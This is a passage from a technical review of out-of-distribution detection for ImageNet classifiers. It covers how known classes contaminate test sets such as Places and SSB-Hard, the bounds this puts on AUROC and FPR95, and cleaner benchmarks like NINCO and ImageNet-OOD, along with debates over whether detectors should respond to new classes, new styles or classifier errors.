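Their own detector, also called MOS, sorts the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and adds an "others" option to each group. A photograph of a dog should get a low probability of "others" in the animal group, while an unfamiliar image should get a high one in all eight. The score is therefore the lowest of these probabilities, with the sign reversed so that higher means more familiar:

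$$S_{\mathrm{MOS}}(x)=-\min_{k}\,p^{k}_{\mathrm{others}}(x)$$

Averaged over the four sets, MOS had an FPR95 of 40.0%, compared with 77.0% for MSP.

### Known objects in the test images

A list of class names doesn't show what is in the photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet. They counted an image as contaminated if it showed an object from any ImageNet-1K class, even in the background. They left out of the count any unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample.

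In Places, 59.5% of the sampled images were contaminated. The margin of error is about five points, so the true share is very probably above half. The contaminated share was 25.6% in Textures but only 2.5% in the iNaturalist plants. The audit didn't cover SUN, but SUN is probably heavily contaminated too, because it includes hayfields, cornfields and oceans, which are among the classes that contaminated Places.

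Some of the contamination comes from classes that overlap with ImageNet's. The Places class "hayfield" overlaps with the ImageNet class "hay". Lagoons fall under ImageNet's "seashore" or "lakeshore", and many underwater scenes show coral reefs or scuba divers, which are both ImageNet classes. In other cases the classes don't overlap, but the photograph happens to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a zebra among the striped textures.

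The figure for Places depends on a strict definition. In a photograph of a desert road with a pole beside it, "pole" is an ImageNet class, so a classifier that gives this answer isn't wrong, and accepting the image is hard to count as a clear error. Someone could still reasonably call it a picture of a road and want a detector to flag it. The hayfield photographs contain a known class, hay, under either definition.

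Test sets built from the larger ImageNet-21K also contain known classes. Some ImageNet-21K classes contain ImageNet-1K classes or fall inside them, and others overlap with them in practice. For example, "police dog" mostly shows German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1K class. SSB-Hard, a set of unknown classes chosen to be close to the known ones, was 41.6% contaminated.

### The best possible score on a contaminated set

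Suppose that a share c of an OOD set shows known classes, and that a detector judges content perfectly, so every clean OOD image scores as less familiar than any ID image. Suppose also that the contaminated images score just like ordinary ID images. In a random pair of an ID image and an OOD image, the detector is always right if the OOD image is clean and right half the time if it is contaminated:

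$$\mathrm{AUROC}=(1-c)\cdot 1+c\cdot\tfrac12=1-\tfrac{c}{2}$$

The threshold that accepts 95% of ID images accepts none of the clean OOD images and 95% of the contaminated ones, so

$$\mathrm{FPR95}=0.95\,c$$

With c = 0.6, a perfect detector has an AUROC of 70% and an FPR95 of 57%. The table applies the formulas to the measured rates. Species consists of iNaturalist photographs, and OpenImage-O contains varied photographs that human labellers marked as OOD.

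| OOD set | Contaminated images | AUROC of a perfect detector | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3% | 56.5% |
| Species | 57.0% | 71.5% | 54.2% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% | 79.2% | 39.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% | 2.4% |

Some published scores are better than these. On Places, Huang and Li report an AUROC of 89.1% and an FPR95 of 49.5% for MOS, and an AUROC of 76.8% even for MSP. On the iNaturalist plants, where the limit hardly matters, they report an AUROC of 98.2% for MOS.

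A detector can beat the limit only by ranking contaminated images below ordinary ImageNet images. Even if MOS ranked every clean Places image correctly, its AUROC on the contaminated ones must have been at least

$$\frac{89.1\%-40.5\%}{0.595}\approx 82\%$$

In at least four of five random pairs, MOS therefore gave a Places photograph containing a known object a lower familiarity score than an ImageNet photograph. This suggests that the score partly reflects differences between the collections, such as wide landscapes in Places where ImageNet usually has a single object in the foreground. But the known object may also be small or half hidden, which could lower the score whichever collection the photograph came from.

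Bitterwolf and colleagues' results before and after cleaning offer a check on the assumption that contaminated images score like ID images. They ran several detectors on the 400 original images of each set and again on the clean ones only. These are the FPR95 values for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K:

| Detector | Places, original | Places, cleaned | Species, original | Species, cleaned |
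|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.5% | 39.9% | 66.2% | 40.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 60.2% | 37.9% | 51.0% | 17.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% | 49.5% | 16.3% |
| ViM | 48.4% | 27.5% | 58.0% | 26.2% |

The drops on Places imply that MSP and the Mahalanobis score accepted roughly three quarters of the removed images, not 95%. If that rate is typical, a detector that makes no mistakes on clean images would have an FPR95 of about 45% on Places. The 49.5% for MOS would then no longer be better than the limit, so it would be weak evidence that MOS recognises the collection. The formulas are a rough guide to how far contamination can move a score.

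### How contamination changes rankings

Speckle from faulty resizing makes a test easier, whereas contamination makes most detectors look worse than they are. Contamination also distorts comparisons between detectors, because it penalises them more if they are better at recognising known objects.

Take an OOD set with 60% contamination. Detector A rejects every clean OOD image and accepts 95% of the known objects, so its FPR95 is 57%. Detector B responds partly to photographic style. It accepts 20% of the clean OOD images but only 40% of the known objects, because they don't look like typical ImageNet photographs. Its FPR95 is

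$$0.4\times 20\%+0.6\times 40\%=32\%$$

A developer would pick B, although it misses a fifth of the unfamiliar objects and rejects most of the familiar ones.

Bitterwolf and colleagues show this happening with a photograph of a flying fox, which isn't an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised some oranges in the background and labelled the image "orange" with high confidence. An older network, ResNet-50, labelled it "squirrel monkey" with low confidence. The test counted the transformer's answer as a failure and the ResNet's as a success.

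Cleaning also widened the gaps between detectors. The Mahalanobis score beat MSP by only one point on the original Places images and by eight points on the clean ones. Relative Mahalanobis moved from just behind MSP to just ahead of it, but the clean set has only about 150 images, so that lead amounts to three photographs.

The energy score may have benefited from contamination in Huang and Li's comparison. Its average FPR95 was 71.0%, six points better than MSP's, but nearly all of that lead came from the two scene sets:

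| OOD set | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 63.7% | 64.9% |
| SUN | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Places | 81.4% | 73.0% |
| Textures | 82.7% | 80.9% |

Energy may be better at detecting landscapes, or it may have scored higher by rejecting known objects in them. It's impossible to tell which from the uncleaned sets.

Contamination may also have exaggerated how much harder detection becomes as the number of classes grows. When Huang and Li trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, MSP's average FPR95 rose from 17% with 50 classes to 77% with 1,000. Hay is one of the 1,000 classes, so a photograph of hay is truly OOD for most networks with 50 classes but not for one with all 1,000. In a variant that kept the total number of training images fixed, FPR95 rose by 57 points on the nearly clean iNaturalist plants and by 74 points on Places. More classes clearly make detection harder,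 but contamination could explain some of the extra rise on Places.

### NINCO, a set checked image by image

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult OOD set for ImageNet requires looking at every image. A program that filtered out the known objects would have to solve the same problem that the test poses. They therefore made NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. More than half of the classes are species of animals, plants and other organisms, and the rest include foods, household objects and a few scenes.

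They first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions and biological classifications. An ImageNet label can list several terms, and they dropped a candidate if it fitted any of them. They excluded Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet label includes "orangutan", although it also gives the scientific name of only the Bornean species. They allowed northern elephant seals because these aren't sea lions.

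The researchers then inspected every photograph themselves. Because 1,000 classes are too many to remember, they displayed a classifier's five best guesses next to each image. They removed images that showed any part of an object from a known class, ambiguous images, and images that didn't show the intended subject, such as pictures of animal tracks.

The table gives FPR95 on NINCO, averaged over the 64 classes. The vision transformer and ConvNeXt were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet-1K. The cosine score measures the angle between an image's features and the nearest class average.

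| Detector | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.9% | 47.2% | 72.4% |
| Energy | 36.9% | 43.3% | 77.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 49.6% | 85.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 42.4% | 69.5% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 41.5% | 78.6% |
| Cosine | 46.0% | 44.2% | 63.0% |

The Mahalanobis score is the best of the six with the vision transformer and the worst with the other two networks. On the older sets, ViM was the best detector for this transformer and relative Mahalanobis was the sixth best. NINCO's subjects also differ from those of the older sets, so contamination may not be the only reason for the change.

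Even the best combination in the table, the vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, fails on some classes. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often take for sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which they take for bagels. The seals are hard for people too, but the photographs contain the necessary information, since a vision transformer trained to recognise the ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of them "fur seal".

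As in the CIFAR tests, pretraining on ImageNet-21K may already have taught the networks some of the "unknown" classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped between NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that don't. Training on those classes therefore doesn't seem to explain the benefit, at least on NINCO.

### The cleaning in OpenOOD v1.5

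Zhang and colleagues removed images that contain known classes from several of their benchmarks. For the CIFAR tests, they left out 1,305 images from Places365 and the 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet. If the Tiny ImageNet images all came from its usual test set of 10,000, about 12% of that set was contaminated, and leaving them in would have limited a perfect detector to an AUROC of 94%.

The first version of the suite also had a different kind of overlap. Some classes of auxiliary outliers appeared in the OOD test sets, so a detector could learn to recognise classes that were supposed to be unfamiliar to it. In v1.5, the two groups share no classes.

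For ImageNet-1K, they dropped SUN and Places, kept the iNaturalist plants and Textures as far-OOD sets, and added OpenImage-O. The near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-Hard. This removes the worst of the original four sets but keeps Textures and adds SSB-Hard. The audit found known classes in a quarter of the Textures images and more than 40% of the SSB-Hard images.

SSB-Hard may also not belong among the near-OOD sets. It is classed as near-OOD because detectors score poorly on it, but contamination lowers their scores even if the unfamiliar images are easy to detect. Known objects in SSB-Hard could therefore account for part of the large gap that Zhang and colleagues report between near-OOD and far-OOD results. With a ResNet-50, the detector SCALE reached an AUROC of 77.2% on SSB-Hard, which would be mediocre if 100% were achievable but is fairly good given the estimated limit of 79.2%.

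The suite has the most extensive published comparison on ImageNet-1K, covering nearly 40 methods. Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best on every dataset. Training classifiers on artificially varied copies of their images tended to improve detection, including in the test that counts known classes in a new style as in-distribution.

### A duplicate photograph and the old sets in 2026

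*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* reports a more basic fault in Places. One of its igloo photographs is also in the ImageNet validation set. The two copies have the same dimensions and 73% of their colour values are identical, with the rest differing only because of how the files were saved. To be scored correct on both, a detector would have to accept the ImageNet copy and reject the Places copy.

The researchers also measured how closely images from the four OOD sets resemble ImageNet photographs, using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. For each image, they found the most similar of 25,000 ImageNet photographs. A similarity threshold that accepted 95% of other ImageNet photographs also accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the OOD images, depending on the set. "Far-OOD" images therefore aren't necessarily far from ImageNet in a model's features. These rates can't be a measure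 of contamination, because the iNaturalist plants were accepted at similar rates and hardly any of them show a known class.

The old sets were still in use in 2026, if only as a point of reference. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* calls them the traditional protocol and runs its main ImageNet tests on the OpenOOD v1.5 sets. But it returns to the original four to check its versions of two detectors against published results. Both detectors use CLIP. MCM compares an image with the names of the ID classes, and NegLabel also compares it with about 10,000 other words. These are their average FPR95 values:

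| Detector | Original four sets, published | Original four sets, rerun | OpenOOD v1.5 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 43.9% | 42.7% | 60.0% |
| NegLabel | 25.4% | 26.0% | 46.2% |

If SUN is as contaminated as Places, a perfect detector would have an average FPR95 of about 35% on the original four sets, by the formula above. NegLabel's average is lower, which may be due to its extra words. A photograph of a hayfield can match a word for the landscape better than it matches "hay", and NegLabel then rejects it even though it shows a known class.

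The perfect detector would average only about 14% on the v1.5 sets, yet both real detectors do much worse there. The new sets are less contaminated but include more unfamiliar classes that closely resemble known ones. The original four sets therefore understated some detectors' ability to recognise known objects, and most of their unfamiliar objects were easy to detect.

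## ImageNet-OOD: whether detectors respond to new classes or to new image styles

Two photo collections usually differ in both content and style, even when the test set contains no known objects, and a single score doesn't show which difference a detector responded to. A high AUROC may mean that the detector will catch new kinds of object, or that it will raise a false alarm whenever a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar style.

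Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a test set with new classes but little change in style. It contains 31,807 images of 637 classes, all from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K, so the photographs in the two datasets look much alike.

### How the researchers removed ambiguous classes

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, from general to specific. Yang and colleagues narrowed down the candidates in four steps:

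1. They dropped the ImageNet-1K classes and everything above or below them in the tree. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes ice cream, which is a known class.
2. They dropped all organisms, because the tree classifies them inconsistently. "Herbivore" contains photographs of cattle, but the tree doesn't connect the two.
3. They dropped classes that a classifier could reasonably treat as variants of a known one. A network that knows only dogs and vehicles may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, so it is debatable whether a cat is new to it.
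4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can distinguish from the known ones by eye, and six more hours removing mislabelled images. Violas look like violins, and nearly all photographs of aqualungs show scuba divers.

After the first two steps, 5,074 candidates remained. Checking each against all 1,000 known classes would have taken more than five million comparisons, so the researchers looked mainly at neighbours in the tree and may have missed some overlaps. Because the second step removed animals and plants, the test set is poor evidence about detecting new species, one of the main uses that Ahmed and Courville had in mind.

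### A small gain over MSP

Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the AUROCs. The first two columns of figures use ordinary ImageNet photographs as the ID set. The last column uses ImageNet-R as the ID set and keeps ImageNet-OOD as the OOD set. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 known classes.

| Detector | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
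|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |

ASH-B keeps only the largest values in the last hidden layer and makes them equal. On OpenImage-O, it beats MSP by 5.5 points, and ViM beats MSP by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, both leads disappear, and the best detector, maximum cosine, beats MSP by only 0.9 points.

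Contamination is unlikely to explain the difference, because only about 5% of OpenImage-O images show known classes. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the detectors disagreed most. ViM tended to flag images that resemble textures, and ASH-B those that contain text. OpenImage-O seems to have more images that differ visually from ImageNet in these ways.

Some detectors may still be better than MSP at finding new classes. SCALE, which the researchers didn't test, beats MSP by about five points on both SSB-Hard and NINCO. SSB-Hard, like ImageNet-OOD, comes from ImageNet-21K, so a change of collection can't explain SCALE's lead there, although the dataset's heavy contamination makes the size of that lead uncertain.

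### Greater sensitivity to style

A detector that responded to content would rate a painting of a known object as more familiar than a photograph of a new one. Every detector is below 50% in the last column of the table, so all of them tend to rate the photograph as more familiar. MSP is nearly at chance, while ViM does this in about 64% of pairs.

Yang and colleagues tested whether renditions such as paintings are easier to detect than new classes simply because they are further from ordinary photographs. They split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, measured with a network trained without labels on a different image collection. Even at similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions more easily than the new classes. The lines fitted to the energy results started at an AUROC of about 86% for ImageNet-R and 77%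 for ImageNet-OOD. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant.

In one example, MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all rated a photograph of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still assigned the correct class a probability of 98%, and MSP still rated the photograph as more familiar than 95% of ImageNet-OOD images. For ViM and ReAct, that figure fell to about 61%.

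To measure the practical cost, the researchers set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted how many correctly classified images it would also reject:

| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-C (distorted) | ImageNet-R (renditions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
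| Nearest neighbours | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

The first three detectors perform almost equally on ordinary photographs. On distorted ones, energy rejects two thirds of the correct answers and MSP rejects about half. A test that uses only ordinary ImageNet photographs as ID can't show this difference.

Some of the sensitivity doesn't depend on training. Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five untrained networks with random weights. The detectors still gave blurred photographs lower familiarity scores than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs higher scores. ImageNet-OOD scored close to 50%, which supports the claim that its images have much the same basic statistics as ImageNet's. The experiment doesn't show how much these statistics contribute in trained networks.

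### Changing class and style separately

Hsu and colleagues had run a simpler version of this comparison in 2020 with DomainNet, which contains the same 345 classes as photographs, sketches, infographics and rough line drawings. They trained a network on photographs of 173 classes and tested it on the other 172 classes, on the known classes in other styles, and on both changes together. These are some of the AUROCs:

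| Test images | MSP | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, photographs | 75.1% | 69.8% |
| Known classes, sketches | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| New classes, sketches | 81.8% | 89.1% |
| Known classes, line drawings | 78.8% | 96.9% |
| New classes, line drawings | 80.5% | 97.4% |

Generalized ODIN reaches an AUROC of 97.4% on line drawings of new classes and 96.9% on line drawings of its training classes, so the new classes add only half a point. A researcher who tested it only on drawings of new classes could mistake its response to style for excellent detection of new classes. On photographs, where only the classes are new, it does worse than MSP, which also responds to style but much less strongly.

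DomainNet has only a few, very different styles. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that there is no sharp point at which an image becomes OOD. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, therefore sorts 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images into eight levels of content shift and eight levels of style shift from ImageNet-1K.

The grading relies on CLIP, the model that matches images with text. Long and colleagues learned a rotation W that splits CLIP's feature vector f into two halves:

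$$fW=[\,f_{\text{content}},\;f_{\text{style}}\,]$$

They trained it on short texts to give similar first halves to texts that name the same object in different styles, and similar second halves to texts that name different objects in the same style. An image's content shift is the distance between its first half and those of the nearest ImageNet-1K images, and its style shift is the corresponding distance for the second half. The split is good but incomplete, since CLIP can still name the right ImageNet class 7% of the time from the style half alone, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

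The table shows how many AUROC points each detector gains or loses per level. ImageNet-21K has few unusual styles, so the researchers also generated images in 51 styles, such as stained glass and papercut.

| Detector | Content, photographs | Style, photographs | Content, generated | Style, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
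| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

On ImageNet-21K, content affects detection more than style does. MSP gains nearly 40 points between the lowest and highest content levels, while a more unusual style slightly lowers detection, perhaps because it makes the content harder to recognise. GradNorm, which computes its score from the network's gradients, responds much less to content than the other detectors. On the generated images, more extreme styles raise the AUROC of several detectors, and the Mahalanobis score responds slightly more to style than to content.

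The two shifts also tend to occur together, even within one large collection. Of the 43,793 ImageNet-21K images graded at the highest level of style shift, 88% were also graded at the highest level of content shift.

### Counting restyled images as in-distribution

Full-spectrum evaluation counts known classes in a new style as ID, as Yang, Zhou and Liu did with the USPS and SVHN digits, so a detector loses points for flagging them. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues add three such sets:

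- 10,000 distorted photographs from ImageNet-C, drawn evenly from its 75 combinations of distortion and severity
- all the renditions in ImageNet-R
- ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating ImageNet's own procedure

Zhang and colleagues report that this is a significant challenge for every current method. Results from Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, help to explain why. They measured how well detectors on a ResNet-50 separate each set from ordinary ImageNet photographs:

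| Test images | Correct response in full-spectrum evaluation | MSP | Nearest neighbours | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | Flag | 72.1% | 63.8% | 77.2% |
| NINCO | Flag | 80.2% | 80.0% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | Accept | 58.7% | 57.6% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet-C | Accept | 78.6% | 85.9% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-R | Accept | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.0% |

A figure near 50% is best for sets that a detector should accept. The detectors come fairly close on ImageNet-V2, but they separate distorted photographs and renditions from ordinary ImageNet about as well as they separate new classes, so no threshold can reject most images of new classes and keep most restyled images of known classes. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by using only the standard ID test images, as Guglielmo and Masana did in their main 2026 comparison.

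Across these designs, drawings, paintings and strong distortions set off many detectors at least as easily as new classes do, and several alternatives to MSP are more sensitive to them than MSP is. The results differ for milder changes. In IS-OOD, ordinary variation among photographs does little to help detection, but the shrinking leads on ImageNet-OOD suggest that even two photo collections can differ enough to add several points. A high score on another collection of ordinary photographs is therefore better evidence that a detector responds to content than a high score on drawings, but small differences between detectors on those photographs are hard to interpret.

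### How training labels limit detection

Long and colleagues also offer an explanation of which changes a classifier can register at all. Training teaches a classifier to use whatever distinguishes its classes and gives it no reason to keep anything else. If class i has average input $\mu_i$, the differences between classes span what they call the semantic difference space:

$$\mathcal{S}=\mathrm{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\;\dots,\;\mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

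They prove that, under certain assumptions, a linear classifier's weights end up entirely inside this space, so a change outside it has no effect on the output, however large the change is.

Long and colleagues ran a simple test with four classes of generated points centred on (±2, ±2, 2, 2), so the classes differed only in the first two coordinates. One group of OOD points was centred on (2, 2, −2, −2), 5.7 units from the nearest class centre. MSP's AUROC on this group was 50.5%, no better than guessing. On another group, centred on (0, 2, 2, 2) and only two units from the nearest class centre, its AUROC was 78.4%. A detector that used the points' coordinates directly would easily have detected the first group, but they left out such detectors to test what the classifier had learned.

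The same pattern appears in photographs. The researchers trained one network on 100 dog breeds and another on the same breeds merged into a single class, "dog", plus 99 other classes. They then tested both on 26 new breeds and on other objects:

| Training labels | MSP on new breeds | MSP on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| One dog class and 99 others | 51.4% | 81.1% |
| 100 separate breeds | 74.0% | 95.2% |

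A network can't detect a new dog breed if it was never trained to tell breeds apart. Long and colleagues conclude that an unseen breed is a fair OOD class for an ImageNet classifier, which has classes for many breeds, but not for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has one class for all dogs.

They also repeated the comparison of class and style on DomainNet, using five styles for training and a sixth for testing. A network that had learned to name objects detected new objects with an AUROC of 75.1%. One that had learned to name styles scored 51.4% on the same images. However, networks trained on objects could also detect some new styles:

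| New style | Known objects labelled correctly | MSP | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line drawings | 14.5% | 80.4% | 88.0% |
| Infographics | 21.9% | 76.2% | 82.7% |
| Clip art | 61.7% | 53.0% | 73.7% |

MSP barely responds to clip art, which the classifier labels nearly as accurately as images in familiar styles, but responds strongly to line drawings, which the classifier usually mislabels. In this test, MSP seems to respond more to the classifier's mistakes than to style. The nearest-neighbour score detects even clip art well above chance.

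### What a detector should flag

Whether a detector should flag a line drawing of a known object depends on what the detector is for. Ahmed and Courville want detectors to flag only new classes, on the premise that a classifier's task determines which differences matter. If the task is to name the object, its style or surroundings shouldn't change the answer. On this view, an image lacks a correct answer only if its class is missing from the list, and the right response to an unfamiliar style is to train a better classifier. But until someone does, a detector that accepts every line drawing lets the classifier's errors through, and the classifier in the last table mislabels more than 85% of these drawings.

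A broader view is that a detector should flag anything from outside the training distribution. Developers measure a model's accuracy on data like the training data, so they don't know how accurate it is on other data. If nobody should rely on an answer of unknown accuracy, the detector should flag all other data, including known classes in a new style. The OD-test of Shafaei and colleagues fits this view, since its detectors must decide whether an image comes from the source dataset. Hsu and colleagues likewise use a single variable for whether an input is in-distribution, and count sketches of known classes as OOD.

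It is hard to decide where the training distribution ends. ImageNet-V2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, but Long and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a network's features to distinguish the two datasets, and it reached an AUROC of 66.5%. A strict detector should apparently flag many ImageNet-V2 photographs, although hardly any user would want that.

An alarm about a distorted photograph is useful only if the classifier mislabels the photograph. Failure detection extends this rule to all inputs, so the detector should flag exactly those that the classifier gets wrong. Wrong answers cause the harm, however ordinary or strange an image looks. The classifier always gets images of new classes wrong, because it has no labels for them.

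| Image | Only new classes | Anything outside the training distribution | Inputs the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph, known class, labelled correctly | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary photograph, known class, mislabelled | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Sketch, known class, labelled correctly | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| Sketch, known class, mislabelled | Accept | Flag | Flag |
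| Photograph, new class | Flag | Flag | Flag |

A typical second-dataset test contains only ordinary photographs of known classes and images of new classes. The correct response to each image is the same under the first two views, so the test can't show which of the two a detector satisfies. But a high score means something different under each view. A detector that catches shrunken scene photographs by their speckle has succeeded if the goal is to notice data from outside the training distribution. Its score is misleading if the goal is only to find new classes, because it would also flag a speckled photograph of a known object and miss a new object without speckle.

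A detector that is better at finding new classes can be worse at failure detection on the same images. Yang and colleagues scored their nine detectors again, adding ImageNet photographs that the classifier had mislabelled to the inputs to flag, and MSP came first in all five comparisons. On OpenImage-O, ASH-B had beaten MSP at finding new classes, 90.1% to 84.6%, but it trailed MSP at finding errors, 88.3% to 90.0%.

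The reason becomes clear when the ID photographs are split by whether the classifier labels them correctly. If a is its accuracy, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=a\cdot\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\cdot\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{mislabelled}}$$

where each term on the right compares one group of ID photographs with the OOD images. Yang and colleagues report these values for ImageNet-OOD:

| Detector | Correct ID vs OOD | Mislabelled ID vs OOD | Correct ID vs mislabelled ID |
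|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 54.7% | 86.4% |
| Maximum logit | 86.3% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Energy | 85.4% | 62.4% | 76.2% |

At 76% accuracy, which is typical of a ResNet-50, the formula gives 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for the maximum logit. The maximum logit does slightly worse on photographs the model labels correctly. Its whole advantage comes from rating photographs the model mislabels as more familiar than MSP does, which helps if the goal is to find new classes but hurts if the goal is to prevent errors.

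Most people who install a detector probably want it to prevent errors, so MSP's record on this task is a serious challenge to the newer methods. But finding new classes is also a legitimate goal. A biologist looking for unknown species, or a developer collecting examples of classes to add to a model, would gain little from alarms about badly photographed sparrows.

### Whether better test sets can solve the problem

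Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on ordinary classifiers measure the wrong thing, and that changing the score or the test set won't fix this. Feature-based scores measure whether the network's features are unusual, while logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which known class fits the input. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

The first mismatch arises because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It was 95% accurate, but its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

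To find out how much information is missing in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate ID from OOD features using labelled examples of both. Its performance indicates the best that any detector using those features could do. Even with a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect.

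Real detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because they also use features that don't help. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space for each OOD set, detection with the Mahalanobis score improved by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, and a developer can't choose which directions to keep without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

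The main problem with scores based on logits is that a classifier can be uncertain for reasons other than seeing a new class. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which one to name. When only these photographs served as ID, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was about 60%. A classifier can also be confident on OOD images, and all the tested scores were close to chance on the "striped" images in Textures. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found zebras, a known class, among those images.

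Li and colleagues examine several proposed remedies and find problems with each:

- **Averaging over many plausible networks.** This measures uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as training data accumulate, although OOD inputs don't become any rarer. In their test, detection got worse with more ID data.
- **Adding a class for "anything else".** A network that learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else, could flag bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
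- **Outlier exposure.** It improved detection on most test sets with new classes, but lowered accuracy on known classes with a covariate shift by more than 10%.

The ImageNet-OOD paper recommends first deciding whether a model should cope with unfamiliar inputs or flag them, and developing methods for estimating the probability that an input comes from another distribution.

The best evidence for a reply comes from the linear classifiers that Long and colleagues trained in much the same way as the oracle. With a ResNet-50, these classifiers reached an AUROC of 96.8% on SSB-Hard and 93.6% on NINCO, while the best of ten detectors on each benchmark reached 77.2% and 85.2%. The features therefore contained most of the information needed to recognise these images. Their dog experiment also suggests that more detailed labels can add some of the missing information, so a network with three classes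 is an extreme case. Li and colleagues prove that a classifier can't be relied on to detect every new class, but it could still detect many of them.

Still, both linear classifiers learned from examples of the same OOD set used to test them, and Lee and Kang's hold-out tests showed that such detectors do considerably worse on an OOD set they haven't seen. The information may be there, but nobody has a reliable way to find it without knowing in advance what kind of OOD data to expect.

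The objection is also weaker if the goal is to prevent errors, because uncertainty about the class is then close to the right thing to measure. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP detects errors with an AUROC of 86.9%. It can't catch errors that a classifier makes with high confidence, and Li and colleagues' argument still holds for those.

Better test sets help reveal that a network is missing information, though they can't supply it. On the iNaturalist plants, the linear classifier of Long and colleagues reached 99.8% and SCALE 97.9%, so there is hardly any gap to explain. Li and colleagues needed ImageNet-OOD, a harder and cleaner set, to make much of their case.

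## Hospital scans, text and other domains: whether detector rankings carry over

Developers rarely have a sample of the unfamiliar inputs their system will meet, so they tend to pick a detector that did well in published tests. This works only if detectors rank in roughly the same order on different data. Most published tests use photographs of everyday objects, but many systems that need a detector process medical scans, documents or pictures from fixed cameras.

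### Three detectors on sixteen pairs of datasets

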